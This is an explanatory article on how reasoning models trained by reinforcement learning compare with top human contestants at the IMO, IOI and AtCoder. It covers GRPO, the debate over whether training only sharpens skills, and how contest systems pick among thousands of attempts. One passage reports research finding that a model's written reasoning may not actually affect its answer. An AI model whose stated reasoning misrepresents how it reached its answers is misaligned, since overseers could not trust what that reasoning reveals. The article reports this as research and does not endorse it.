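# Reasoning models against elite human contestants in mathematics and programming

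## Which human authors the models are measured against

Large language models are computer programs that produce text one small piece at a time using a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings. Since 2024, their developers have entered them in the hardest mathematics and programming contests for people, or scored them on the same problems. Some of these systems now finish above every human entrant. What this result shows depends on which people the models are compared with. Most of the people whose writing the models learned from could not solve a single problem at such a contest, while the problem setters already knew the answers.

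A text predictor, or base model, learns only to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of mostly human writing. The online essay *Process vs. Product* describes the steps. The network starts with random connection strengths, so when given an input such as "The capital of France is", it returns something arbitrary, perhaps "toaster". Training then adjusts the connections to make "Paris" more likely and every other continuation less likely, and repeats this trillions of times with other inputs. More exactly, the network assigns a probability *p* to each possible next piece, and training lowers the average of −log *p* for the piece that actually came next. This average, called the loss, would reach zero only if the model gave the true continuation a probability of 1 every time.

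Reinforcement learning trains a model with scores instead of example text. The model makes an attempt, a procedure scores it, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In mathematics and programming, the score can be a checkable reward, given when an answer, program or proof passes a check, whether or not it resembles anything a person would write. A reasoning model is a language model that has had this further training and writes a long chain of working before it answers.

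### The contests

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), first held in 1959, is the world mathematics championship for secondary-school students. More than 110 countries send teams of up to six. Contestants sit two papers on consecutive days, with four and a half hours to solve the three problems on each, and must write complete proofs. Each problem is worth 7 points, so the maximum score is 42. According to the IMO, only a few of the more than 600 contestants reach it each year, and sometimes only one or none do.

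The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is the counterpart in programming, where school students compete individually. Under the 2026 rules, contestants get three tasks and five hours on each of two days. Each task is worth up to 100 points, for a maximum of 600. Contestants can earn some of the points by solving restricted versions of a task, and they see their score after every submission.

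At the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three students from the same university share one computer and have five hours to work on ten or more problems. There is no partial credit. ICPC ranks teams by the number of problems they solve and then by total time, adding 20 minutes for each rejected attempt at a problem they later solve.

Codeforces is a website that runs timed programming contests throughout the year for anyone who registers. It uses contest placings to give each participant a numerical rating, which predicts how they will finish against other entrants.

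AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, invites twelve people to each of the two divisions of its World Tour Finals, based on their results over the previous year. In the Algorithm division, contestants write programs that compute exact answers efficiently, and AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* lists five tasks with fixed point values totaling 8,300. In the Heuristic division, contestants try to score as high as they can on one open-ended task. They had two days for it in 2026, and AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* describes a final ranking based on inputs not used for the provisional one.

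### Four human yardsticks

The typical author is the ordinary writer of the web text a model learned from. This is a low standard for olympiad problems. Web text also includes the work of excellent mathematicians and programmers, so a model could far surpass the typical author and still do nothing that those experts could not.

The best contestant is the highest-placed person in a contest, working under its time limit. How strong that person is depends on who may enter. IMO admits only people under 20 who have not started university, and ICPC excludes anyone who has already competed in two World Finals. The AtCoder finals have no such limits and draw on the strongest regular competitors on the site, so their winner is harder to beat than an olympiad's. Time and reference materials also matter, because a professional mathematician with a free month and a library is a different opponent from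 a seventeen-year-old with four and a half hours and no references.

Problem setters write problems and reference solutions in advance, without the contest's time limit. Under the IMO's *Regulations* (2025), each country other than the host may propose up to six problems, which must be new and come with solutions. ICPC's judges solve every problem beforehand, in languages from at least two of three groups. IOI sets its time and memory limits relative to an "expected solution", for example at double what that solution needs. At least one person has therefore already solved each problem, so even a maximum score can show only that an entrant has caught up with the setters.

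The last comparison is with everyone together, and it applies to problems that nobody has solved. A contest that requires a reference solution cannot include such a problem. The Heuristic division comes closer, since its problems are of a kind whose optimal solution is difficult to find, according to *THIRD Programming Contest 2026(AtCoder Heuristic Contest 061) Announcement* (atcoder_official, 2026). Even there, a new record is only the best answer to a task that people first saw that week. An old conjecture that generations of mathematicians have failed to settle is a much harder test.

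The result of the 2026 Algorithm final compares differently with each of these. OpenAI's system solved all five tasks for 8,300 points, while the best human finalist scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). No human finalist solved the third or the fifth task. The system clearly passed both the typical author and the best contestant, but it only drew level with the problem setter, who had worked under quite different conditions. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm(Open Contest)*, the page of a parallel public contest on the same tasks, names a single writer, maroonrk, and AtCoder could judge submissions as they arrived only because it already knew what a correct answer looked like. The result has no bearing on unsolved problems. A year earlier, The Decoder also notes, an OpenAI system came sixth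 at IOI 2025, behind five human contestants but far above the typical author.

### Prediction and imitation

Many people expected that models would never surpass even the second of these standards. They reasoned that a text predictor learns to continue what people wrote, so its ability should settle near that of the writers. One commenter in the debate described skilled Google engineers who argued that even a very large network must stop at human level because the internet is at human level.

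Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that predicting a text can take more skill than writing it. (GPT is OpenAI's name for its family of language models.) One of his examples is a list on the internet in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, then the first prime, then the second. He doesn't specify the primes, but with 43 and 47 the line would read 2,021, 43, 47. The person who compiled the list only had to pick the two primes and multiply them. The predictor sees 2,021 first and has to factor it to predict 43 well.

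The loss measures the difference between a predictor that factors the product and one that ignores it. Suppose the compiler picked two different primes at random from the 21 that have two digits. A predictor that ignores the product can do no better than give each prime a probability of 1/21, so its loss on the first factor is ln 21, about 3.0. A predictor that factors the product gives 1/2 each to 43 and 47, since it can't tell which comes first, and its loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Factoring a product of two-digit primes is school arithmetic. With primes of several hundred digits, a computer can still multiply them easily, but nobody knows how to factor the product in a practical time on existing machines. A predictor that managed it would still have a lower loss, so training keeps favouring greater skill well beyond the author's own.

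Ordinary text has the same property in a weaker form. Scientists can report the results of an experiment they ran, whereas someone predicting the numbers must anticipate the outcome. Similarly, a predictor has to work out which slip a person will make, though the person makes it without trying. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who guesses a character's mistakes and performs them, which does not make her equally prone to error. A commenter on the post quoted the pseudonymous writer janus, who argues more generally that what a system can learn from a body of data is not capped at "the most capable trajectory" in it.

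Jan Kulveit, who accepted the post's conclusion, raised the strongest objection in a comment. He argued that the ideal performance on a task is a poor guide to what a system with limited resources will learn from it. People who try to predict winning lottery numbers would profit from success, but that doesn't show they can do it. A predictor of finite size gains most by using its capacity where a little computation lowers the loss a lot. Factoring products of enormous primes takes a huge amount of computation to predict a few rare lines of text, so a real model will simply accept the loss. Kulveit added that the simplest way to predict a person's systematic errors is often to emulate the process that produced them, so a predictor may still end up imitating people. He also rejected the post's stronger claim that a GPT's training task is harder than being an actual human, because brains also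 predict their sensory input and that task has no upper limit either. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* draws a similar comparison between people and models.

Yudkowsky replied that he had meant to refute only the argument that imitating human text cannot make a system smarter than the text, and the two agreed on that point. Another commenter defended the post more narrowly, arguing that what matters is the direction in which training pushes a model already at about human level, and that in tasks like the list of primes it still pushes upward. This seems right, but it doesn't answer Kulveit's question of how far training pushes a model of a given size.

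Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, refined the point in a comment on another copy of the post. He described a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, and in that sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem, but winning a third of the time is unremarkable. Christiano thought the more useful question was whether a model thinks best in order to predict what a person would say, or by predicting what a person would say. If a model forecasts a news event better when it first writes out a person's step-by-step reasoning, then part of its ability comes from copying human steps, which work for the model for the same reason they work for people. He expected this to remain an empirical question as long as models were far from perfect prediction.

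People in this debate tend to conflate two claims. The first is that training a model to predict text does not, in principle, limit it to the ability of the people who wrote the text. The list of primes is enough to establish this, and Kulveit and Christiano both grant it. The second is that actual models have surpassed the best people. Establishing that requires results, reported with the conditions under which the systems and the people worked, and no argument about the loss can replace them. Yudkowsky himself wrote in the same post that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, was still not as smart as a human in many ways.

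Such results also would not vindicate prediction by itself, because the systems that compete are more than text predictors. In the same discussion, a commenter called titotal argued that a GPT trained on every human chess game would put its effort into modelling how Magnus Carlsen plays, and that Stockfish, a chess program built to win, would crush it. Tom Shlomi answered that many texts give the outcome before the events that led to it. If game records name the winner first, a good enough predictor prompted with a win for White could produce better play than any in the records. Neither cited an experiment. Titotal's contrast between predicting moves and playing to win still shows what a checkable reward adds, since a program that passes its tests earns the reward even if no person has ever written one like it.

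Reinforcement learning does not account for every win over the best contestant. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes a system that outscored the top human at IOI 2026. The language model inside it had received only supervised fine-tuning, which is further training to reproduce worked examples.

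## How reinforcement learning changes a text predictor

A reasoning model goes through two stages of training, each of which optimises a different quantity. The first stage, pretraining, produces the text predictor. A program splits human texts into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and training adjusts the network's settings θ to maximise the average of

log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁),

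the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to token number *t* after the tokens before it. Maximising this average is the same as lowering the loss in the example of the two primes.

In the second stage, the model writes an answer *y*, including its working, to a problem *x*. A check then gives the answer a reward *r* of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. Training now maximises J(θ), the average reward over the answers the model itself tends to write.

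A bare pass or fail does not show which settings to change. The policy-gradient method gets around this. "Policy" is the field's word for a rule that chooses actions. Here it means the model, and π(*y*|*x*) is the probability the model gives to a whole answer. The average reward is the sum, over all possible answers, of π(*y*|*x*) times *r*. The check does not depend on θ, so a small change in θ alters only the probabilities, and the rate of change of any probability π equals π times the rate of change of log π. The slope of J is therefore the average, over answers the model writes, of

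*r*(*x*, *y*) × ∇ log π(*y*|*x*),

where ∇ stands for the direction in settings that raises a quantity fastest. Training estimates this average from a handful of sampled answers. Pretraining also follows the slope of a log probability, but there the text comes from a person and every text counts. In reinforcement learning the text comes from the model, and it counts only as far as it passes the check.

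### Group Relative Policy Optimization

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of such training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the current model writes a group of 16 answers. In mathematics, the check compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs the code on test cases. Answers also earn a reward of equal weight for keeping to a set layout, with the working separate from the result. GRPO then gives each answer an advantage,

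*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group),

and training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the rest.

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average reward (ignoring the layout reward) is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is about +3.9, so training reinforces a rare success much more strongly. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward on that question.

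GRPO keeps the updates small in two ways. It compares the new probability of each answer with the old one and stops rewarding the change once their ratio leaves a narrow band around 1. It also subtracts a small penalty, the KL divergence, which grows as the model's probabilities drift from those of a saved reference copy. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift without tying the model to its starting point. Each step used 32 questions and 512 answers, and training ran for 10,400 steps.

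DeepSeek applied this procedure directly to a text predictor, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It skipped the usual first stage of training on worked examples because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning might restrict what the model could find. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a selective school contest with whole-number answers, the model's average success rate on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. When the model answered each problem repeatedly and submitted its most frequent answer, the figure rose to 86.7%. Nature Asia's summary of the version published in *Nature* in September 2025 gives the same 77.9% for R1-Zero and 79.8% for DeepSeek-R1, a successor whose training also included human-style examples.

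DeepSeek compared R1-Zero with the average AIME participant, and the model clearly did better. The average participant is a far better mathematician than the typical author of web text, but far weaker than the best contestant. Some of the model's gain came from longer reasoning. Its answers grew steadily during training, and their length and accuracy both jumped at about step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens.

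### What the reward leaves out

Suppose 2% of the solutions posted to a problem are correct. If nothing in the preceding text suggests an expert author, an ideal text predictor would also solve the problem 2% of the time, and a higher success rate would make it a worse predictor of those posts. Reinforcement learning instead rewards correct answers, so the reward is highest when the model solves the problem every time.

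*DeepSeek-R1* reports that, as a side effect of training, R1-Zero's working was hard to read and mixed languages, especially English and Chinese. For the successor model, DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly lowered performance in its tests. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* explains that mathematics and code suit this training better than chat does because their answers can be verified, whereas human preferences are subjective.

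The reward also doesn't depend on whether the written reasoning affects the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested this effect by cutting a model's reasoning short at different points and checking whether the answer changed. On tasks where the answer depended little on the reasoning after training, models trained to answer without any reasoning improved by a similar amount. A correct final answer is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning is sound, which matters when researchers count successes over many attempts.

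### Counting attempts

If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If each independent attempt has a probability *p* = 2% of succeeding, a hundred attempts include at least one success about 87% of the time. With *p* = 1 in 100,000, a 50% chance of at least one success takes about 69,000 attempts. Researchers usually estimate the chance of at least one success by drawing a fixed number of answers to each problem, counting the correct ones, and averaging over a set of problems. The measure assumes that something can recognise the correct answer, which is a separate difficulty in a real contest.

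The ranking of two models by average score can reverse when they get more attempts at each problem. For example, a text predictor might have a 2% chance of solving any problem in a set on each attempt, while a trained model always solves half of the problems and never solves the others. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 50% and the text predictor 2%. If a problem counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, more attempts leave the trained model at 50%, while the text predictor overtakes it at 35 attempts and reaches 87% at 100. The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve some of the problems at all.

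### The case that training only sharpens

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. For mathematics, the starting models were text predictors from the Qwen2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters (adjustable settings), and the problems ranged from school arithmetic to AIME 2024. For programming and for mathematics with images, the starting models had already had some training after pretraining. With one attempt per problem, the models trained by reinforcement learning solved more. The starting models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then went ahead. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter text predictor led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

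They also followed one 7-billion-parameter model through training. The table gives the percentage of problems it solved on Omni-MATH, a held-out set of olympiad-level problems, and on MATH500, an easier set.

| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (text predictor) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
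| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Single-attempt scores rise steeply, while scores at 256 attempts end lower than they began. This pattern is less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. On MATH500, all six reinforcement learning algorithms the team compared finished slightly above the text predictor at 256 attempts, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. The text predictor already solves 96% of that set, so a small lead or deficit is weak evidence about new ability.

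Two further findings support the view that training reuses abilities the model already has. On AIME 2024, the text predictor solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, of which the starting model had solved 19. The team also measured the perplexity of the trained model's answers under the text predictor, which is the exponential of the average of −log *p* per token. It was low, like that of the answers the text predictor was most likely to write. This test used only two problems, with 16 answers from each model. It also averages over whole answers, so one decisive token that the text predictor gave a chance of 1 in 1,000 would raise the perplexity of a thousand-token answer by less than 1%.

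Lucky guesses could inflate the text predictor's score when it gets many attempts at each problem, since a wrong argument can end in the right number. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems that each model had solved. For the text predictor, five of the six clear cases included at least one valid argument. The programming results are also hard to explain by guessing, because a program has to pass every test.

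Yue and colleagues concluded that training makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce, but that its ability remains bounded by the original text predictor. Researchers call this sharpening. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) explains that if training mostly concentrates probability on outputs that were already plausible under the model, the gains should level off at a point set by pretraining. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar view by arguing that the KL penalty confines training to redistributing probability within the pretrained distribution. The penalty can't fully explain sharpening, though, because Yue and colleagues left it out when they compared algorithms.

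One explanation of how reinforcement learning changes a text predictor is that the model can learn only from answers it has produced. There are so many possible texts that a model without pretraining would almost never produce one that earns a reward. Pretraining makes rewards reachable, but it also keeps nearly every sample close to what the text predictor would write. Samples that stray far from it are mostly nonsense and earn nothing.

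### Learning from experience

By contrast, David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that a new generation of agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mostly from experience. TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) reports their claim that progress from supervised learning on human data alone is slowing. Their argument builds on Sutton's 2019 essay, which The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* summarises as saying that the largest advances in AI have come from systems that improve themselves with massive computation and little built-in human knowledge. *DeepSeek-R1* likewise argues that human examples cap a model's performance and keep it from finding better ways of reasoning that no person uses.

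The main precedent is Go, where programs surpassed the best players by learning from games against themselves. The analogy with mathematics is limited because a model can fail every attempt at a problem far beyond it, and GRPO then gives it no signal. When two copies of a Go program play each other, one wins, so even a bad player gets a useful signal from the first game. Yue and colleagues accept that learning from experience has no known upper limit in Go, and like Silver and Sutton, they recommend letting models interact with an environment over many turns. The two groups disagree about whether training in 2025 already worked the way Silver and Sutton describe.

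### Replies from longer training and larger models

One reply is that Yue and colleagues stopped training too early. NVIDIA's ProRL trained a model for thousands of steps, but its gains levelled off. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took that 1.5-billion-parameter model after 3,000 steps and continued training it with 512 answers per question instead of 16. Its mathematics scores started to rise again, whereas they fell when training continued with 16 answers. They attribute the difference to correct continuations that a small sample misses. When the sampled answers earn more reward than penalty, the update lowers the probability of everything outside the sample, including those correct continuations, and a larger sample misses fewer of them. This is good evidence that a plateau can come from the training recipe. It does not show that the model went beyond what its text predictor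 could reach, because a model can keep improving while it is still learning to find the text predictor's rarer solutions reliably. Yue and colleagues had seen a smaller effect of the same kind when they increased the number of answers per question from 8 to 32, which improved scores at 128 attempts.

Evidence from models of up to 35 billion parameters suggests that larger models show the pattern more strongly. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 text predictors with their publicly released trained versions on tasks that take several steps with software tools. The researchers chose these tasks because text predictors have probably seen few examples of them, so training should have had more to add. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the 31-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma 4 family solved over 85% of tasks at least once in 128 attempts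 before training, and 56% afterwards. The number of attempts needed for the text predictor to overtake its trained version fell from more than 128 for the smallest Gemma model to about 3 for the largest.

Their breakdown of the WebShop results closely resembles the imaginary pair of models above. Training raised the share of tasks the model solved on every attempt from 0% to 26%, but it also raised the share it never solved from 12.4% to 44%. The comparison is limited as evidence about contest systems because Oh and colleagues switched off the trained models' long reasoning mode in the main comparison and gave only the text predictors extra help with instructions and tool formats. The same help made the trained models worse. The developers also did not fully disclose how they trained these models, so the losses may not all come from reinforcement learning.

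### Is the trained model only a sharper text predictor?

Reinforcement learning seems to do more than make a text predictor more confident in the answers it already favours. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether sharpening a model's probabilities could reproduce the gains from training. They used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, whose accuracy on 120 AIME problems had risen from 10.0% to 19.3% with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Instead of training the original model, they sampled its answers in proportion to the fourth power of their probability, which makes likely answers far more likely. This gave no consistent gain on AIME, partly because of the sampler itself, which also left more answers unfinished. On the easier MATH500 problems, it gained 2.35 points, against about 13 for reinforcement learning.

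They then let the text predictor write the answers and replaced its token with the trained model's only where the two models' most likely next tokens differed. That happened at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain on AIME. Making the text predictor begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain with no other replacements, which suggests that the text predictor could already solve those problems and needed only a different opening. Later replacements contributed more, and substituting the text predictor's own most likely token at the same positions recovered only a small part of that extra gain. At 256 attempts per problem, the combination solved 67.5% of problems and the trained model alone solved 61.4%, though the combination runs both models at every token.

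Zhang and colleagues' results fit neither extreme well. Almost all of the text still comes from the text predictor, but the few decisions that matter are ones it would not have favoured, even after sharpening. This also explains how Yue and colleagues could find the trained model's answers unsurprising on average even though they contained important choices that came from training.

### Problems with no correct answer to reinforce

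Reinforcement learning can only make correct answers more likely if the model sometimes produces them. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) concentrated on problems that a model failed in all 256 attempts, where every group of answers is likely to have zero advantage. In each of three rounds, they found such problems, gave the model a few worked solutions from a teacher to problems near the edge of its ability, and then ran ordinary GRPO. Across five starting models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 points, compared with a fall of 0.5 points under ordinary reinforcement learning.

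Cai and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning can turn a little outside guidance into lasting ability, but the new ideas may have come from the guidance. Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, raises the whole pass@k curve.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) offers more direct evidence that reinforcement learning can produce new skill. The paper uses generated families of programming problems, including some that a pretrained model never solved in many attempts. During reinforcement learning, the reward stayed near zero for a long time, then accuracy climbed abruptly to nearly perfect. The strong form of the pure sharpening hypothesis predicts no such improvement, because the model had no correct solutions to amplify. However, the problems come from templates, so the model could learn from many variations on one idea,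 which an olympiad contestant does not get.

### Combining skills

A long solution can be almost impossible for a text predictor even when each step is fairly easy. Suppose a problem needs five steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, independently. It solves the whole problem once in 100,000 attempts on average, so it needs about 69,000 attempts for an even chance of success. If training raises each step to 90%, the model solves the problem in 59% of attempts. Training can therefore make a practically unreachable solution likely just by making each step more reliable. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues along these lines that reinforcement learning on solvable sub-tasks builds chains of reasoning that the text predictor lacked.

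Experiments have given mixed results on how easily models learn to combine steps. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, their models could handle more numbers than they had trained on, as well as new arrangements of operations. *OMEGA* (2025) found large gains on separate mathematical skills, but these often failed to carry over to problems that combined the skills. Accuracy was near zero in most cases where a problem required a new strategy. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on chained problems brought no improvement unless earlier supervised training had included some chained examples.

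Much of the difference comes from what the models practised. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compared training on separate skills with training on whole tasks and found that training on separate skills was not enough. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems, where the second needs the answer to the first, and tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after ordinary training, and a 30-billion-parameter model averaged 78%, compared with 58%. The models had not practised chains of three, so simple memory of the training problems would not produce these gains.

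### Evidence that would separate sharpening from a new skill

A network gives every possible text some probability above zero, so in the strictest sense the text predictor can already produce every solution before reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even choosing tokens at random would produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. The claim that a solution was "already there" is therefore useful only if it specifies a number of attempts. Cai and colleagues propose a workable test that gives both models the same large number of attempts and checks whether the trained model solves problems that the text predictor did not. If it does, they count the boundary of what the model can solve as having moved. If only the single-attempt score improves, training has mostly raised the probability of solutions the text predictor could already produce.

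A text predictor can fail a problem hundreds of times and still be able to solve it. If it solves a problem 1.2% of the time, it will fail all of 256 attempts about one time in twenty. During training, a GRPO group of 16 attempts would still contain a correct answer about one time in six, so reinforcement learning could make correct answers more common without teaching any new skill. To show that training taught a new skill, researchers therefore need many more attempts on the problems that appear impossible, or an estimate of how likely the text predictor was to take each decisive step in the trained model's solution. They also need problems that are absent from the pretraining data, training without a teacher's solutions, and a check on the argument as well as the answer.

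Even then, the test can mislead in both directions. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) argues that sharpening dominates current training, but acknowledges that a better score over many attempts does not prove that a model has found strategies outside its original distribution. Park and colleagues argue that such scores hide which combinations of skills a model has learned, and they found evidence for this by classifying the model's solutions.

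The experiments in this dispute mostly used models of 1.5 to 35 billion parameters and problems much easier than those in the hardest contests. To run the same test on a system that has beaten the best contestants, its developer would have to give the underlying text predictor many thousands of attempts at each of the same contest problems.

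## Parallel attempts and computation during a contest

Developers of contest systems already make thousands of attempts at each problem, though with the trained model rather than the underlying text predictor. Contests accept only a few of these attempts. The IOI, for example, allows 50 submissions per problem. A contest entry therefore needs both a model and software that runs many copies of it at once, tests the programs they write, and decides which ones to submit. Researchers call the computation this uses "test-time compute".

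Picking out a correct attempt can be harder than generating one. Suppose a model writes a correct program once in 1,000 attempts. Ten thousand attempts will almost certainly include at least one correct program, and probably about ten. But if the system picks 50 of them at random, it has only a 5% chance of including a correct one. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, so it doesn't measure how well a system selects among its attempts.

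The usual remedy is to group programs by their outputs. If a problem has one right answer for each input, all correct programs must agree on every valid input, while wrong programs can fail in many ways. The system has the model write test inputs, runs every candidate program on them, and clusters programs with identical outputs. It can then submit just one program from a cluster, since the others would probably get the same result. If the tests miss a rare kind of input, a program that fails on it may end up in the same cluster as the correct ones.

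### OpenAI's system at IOI 2024

OpenAI described an entry of this kind in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). The system, o1-ioi, was a version of the reasoning model o1 with further reinforcement learning on hard programming problems. It took part live in IOI 2024 through a portal hosted by a member of the olympiad's technical committee. It had ten hours for the six problems and the same limit as the contestants, 50 submissions per problem.

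Each IOI problem has restricted versions called subtasks, and a contestant's best score on each one counts. OpenAI split every problem into separate problems, one per subtask, and had the model write 10,000 programs for each. The model also wrote generators, which produce random test inputs, and validators, which check whether an input obeys the subtask's rules. OpenAI kept an input if at least 75% of the validators accepted it, and collected 256 inputs per subtask. It then grouped programs that gave the same outputs on all 256 into clusters.

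A formula then ranked the clusters by the average score of their programs, minus a deduction for every submission already made from the cluster. Each program's score combined a learned estimate of its quality with penalties for failing tests. OpenAI set the weights by random search on problems from earlier IOIs, simulating the submission process each time.

The system submitted programs for the hardest subtask first and rotated through the others. When it solved an easier subtask, it used that solution to check candidate programs for any harder subtask that contained all of the easier one's cases. It discarded any candidate whose output differed from the solution's on those cases.

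o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile of contestants. Fifty random submissions per problem would have averaged 156, so the elaborate selection procedure gained about 57 points. With a limit of 10,000 submissions and no selection at all, the score would have been 362.14, just above the gold threshold of about 360. The 149 points between the two totals came from programs that the system had written but did not pick out. A contestant gets no credit for a solution left in a drawer, so 213 is the contest result, and 362.14 measures only what the model could generate.

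OpenAI later tested a successor, o3, on the same six problems with a simpler method that did not use clusters or separate subtasks. The model received each whole problem in one prompt and made 1,024 attempts, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. This scored 395.64, above the gold threshold. o3 did some of the checking within individual attempts, often by writing a slow program that tried every possibility and comparing its outputs with those of the fast program on small inputs.

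OpenAI trained this version of o3 on data from before IOI 2024 and searched the training set for the problems. A test after the event is still weaker evidence than a live entry, because developers can adjust their procedure knowing how each submission would score.

### Gold level with an open-weight model

Outsiders cannot rerun OpenAI's entries because the company keeps its strongest models private. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) compared four models that anyone can download. The best of the four was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which they tested on the IOI 2025 problems after the contest, using the official grading programs.

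The model wrote 5,000 programs for each of the 39 subtasks, or 195,000 in all. The system sorted these into clusters using 100 test inputs per subtask and chose the program with the longest written reasoning to represent each cluster. The model then compared each representative with those of ten randomly chosen clusters, picking the better program each time. The system ranked the clusters by wins and submitted programs from the top ones, up to 50 per problem.

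The system averaged 332.27 points over five runs with 50 programs per subtask. With 5,000, it scored 446.75 in a single run, only about 8 points above the gold threshold of 438.3. When NVIDIA researchers later ran another system five times on one olympiad, its totals differed by as much as 50 points.

Samadi and colleagues also applied several selection rules to the same 5,000 programs per subtask.

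| Rule for choosing submissions | Score at IOI 2025 |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning | 277.36 |
| Largest clusters | 299.87 |
| Random choice | 300.10 |
| Clusters whose outputs are the most common | 314.22 |
| Tournament, with a random program representing each cluster | 406.49 |
| Tournament, with the longest-reasoning program representing each cluster | 446.75 |

Choosing at random from 5,000 programs did worse than using the full method with 50, so extra attempts helped only if the system could recognise the good ones. Majority voting helped DeepSeek's model on AIME, where the correct answer was often the most common one. But on IOI problems, correct programs are rare, and the most common output is often wrong.

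o3 reached its gold-level score with much the same simple selection rule as the one in the first row, which suggests that the rule was not the source of its success. The model itself was better, and it tested its own programs before answering.

Writing the programs took about 7.3 billion tokens, and the tournament to choose among them took another 7.3 billion. The best program was in one of the 50 top-ranked clusters for 35 of the 39 subtasks. However, the subtasks of a problem share its 50 submissions, so the system could not try 50 clusters for each subtask.

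### Conditions for comparing systems with people

A time limit restricts how much a person can think much more than it restricts how much a parallel system can compute. If 1,000 attempts take 20 minutes each, one machine needs about two weeks to run them and 1,000 machines need 20 minutes. Codeforces awards more points for faster solutions, so when OpenAI simulated those contests, it gave o3 the median score of the people who had solved the same problem with the same number of failed attempts, instead of using o3's real speed.

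The time limit still forces some tradeoffs. For a live run at IOI 2026, NVIDIA stored its model's parameters at lower numerical precision so that it could make more attempts. Ginsburg reports that the model then wrote 3.7 times as fast, but its average score from a single attempt on the IOI 2025 problems fell from 59.4% to 52.8%.

Developers disclose total computation less than any other condition. Samadi and colleagues report using 14.6 billion tokens and note that OpenAI has published neither the computation nor the method behind its IOI 2025 score. NVIDIA used up to 760 processors at IOI 2026 and planned for 1,800 programs per problem. If these programs were as long as the model's answers to the previous year's problems, they totaled roughly 0.9 billion tokens, though from a much larger model. Ginsburg accepts that the result does not compare the model and the contestants on equal resources.

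Which tools are fair depends on the contest. IMO contestants work with pen and paper, so a system that ran code would have an advantage over them. IOI contestants can compile and test programs, and a system that tests its own candidate programs is doing the same thing on a larger scale. Internet access raises a separate problem because it can expose a system to leaked solutions.

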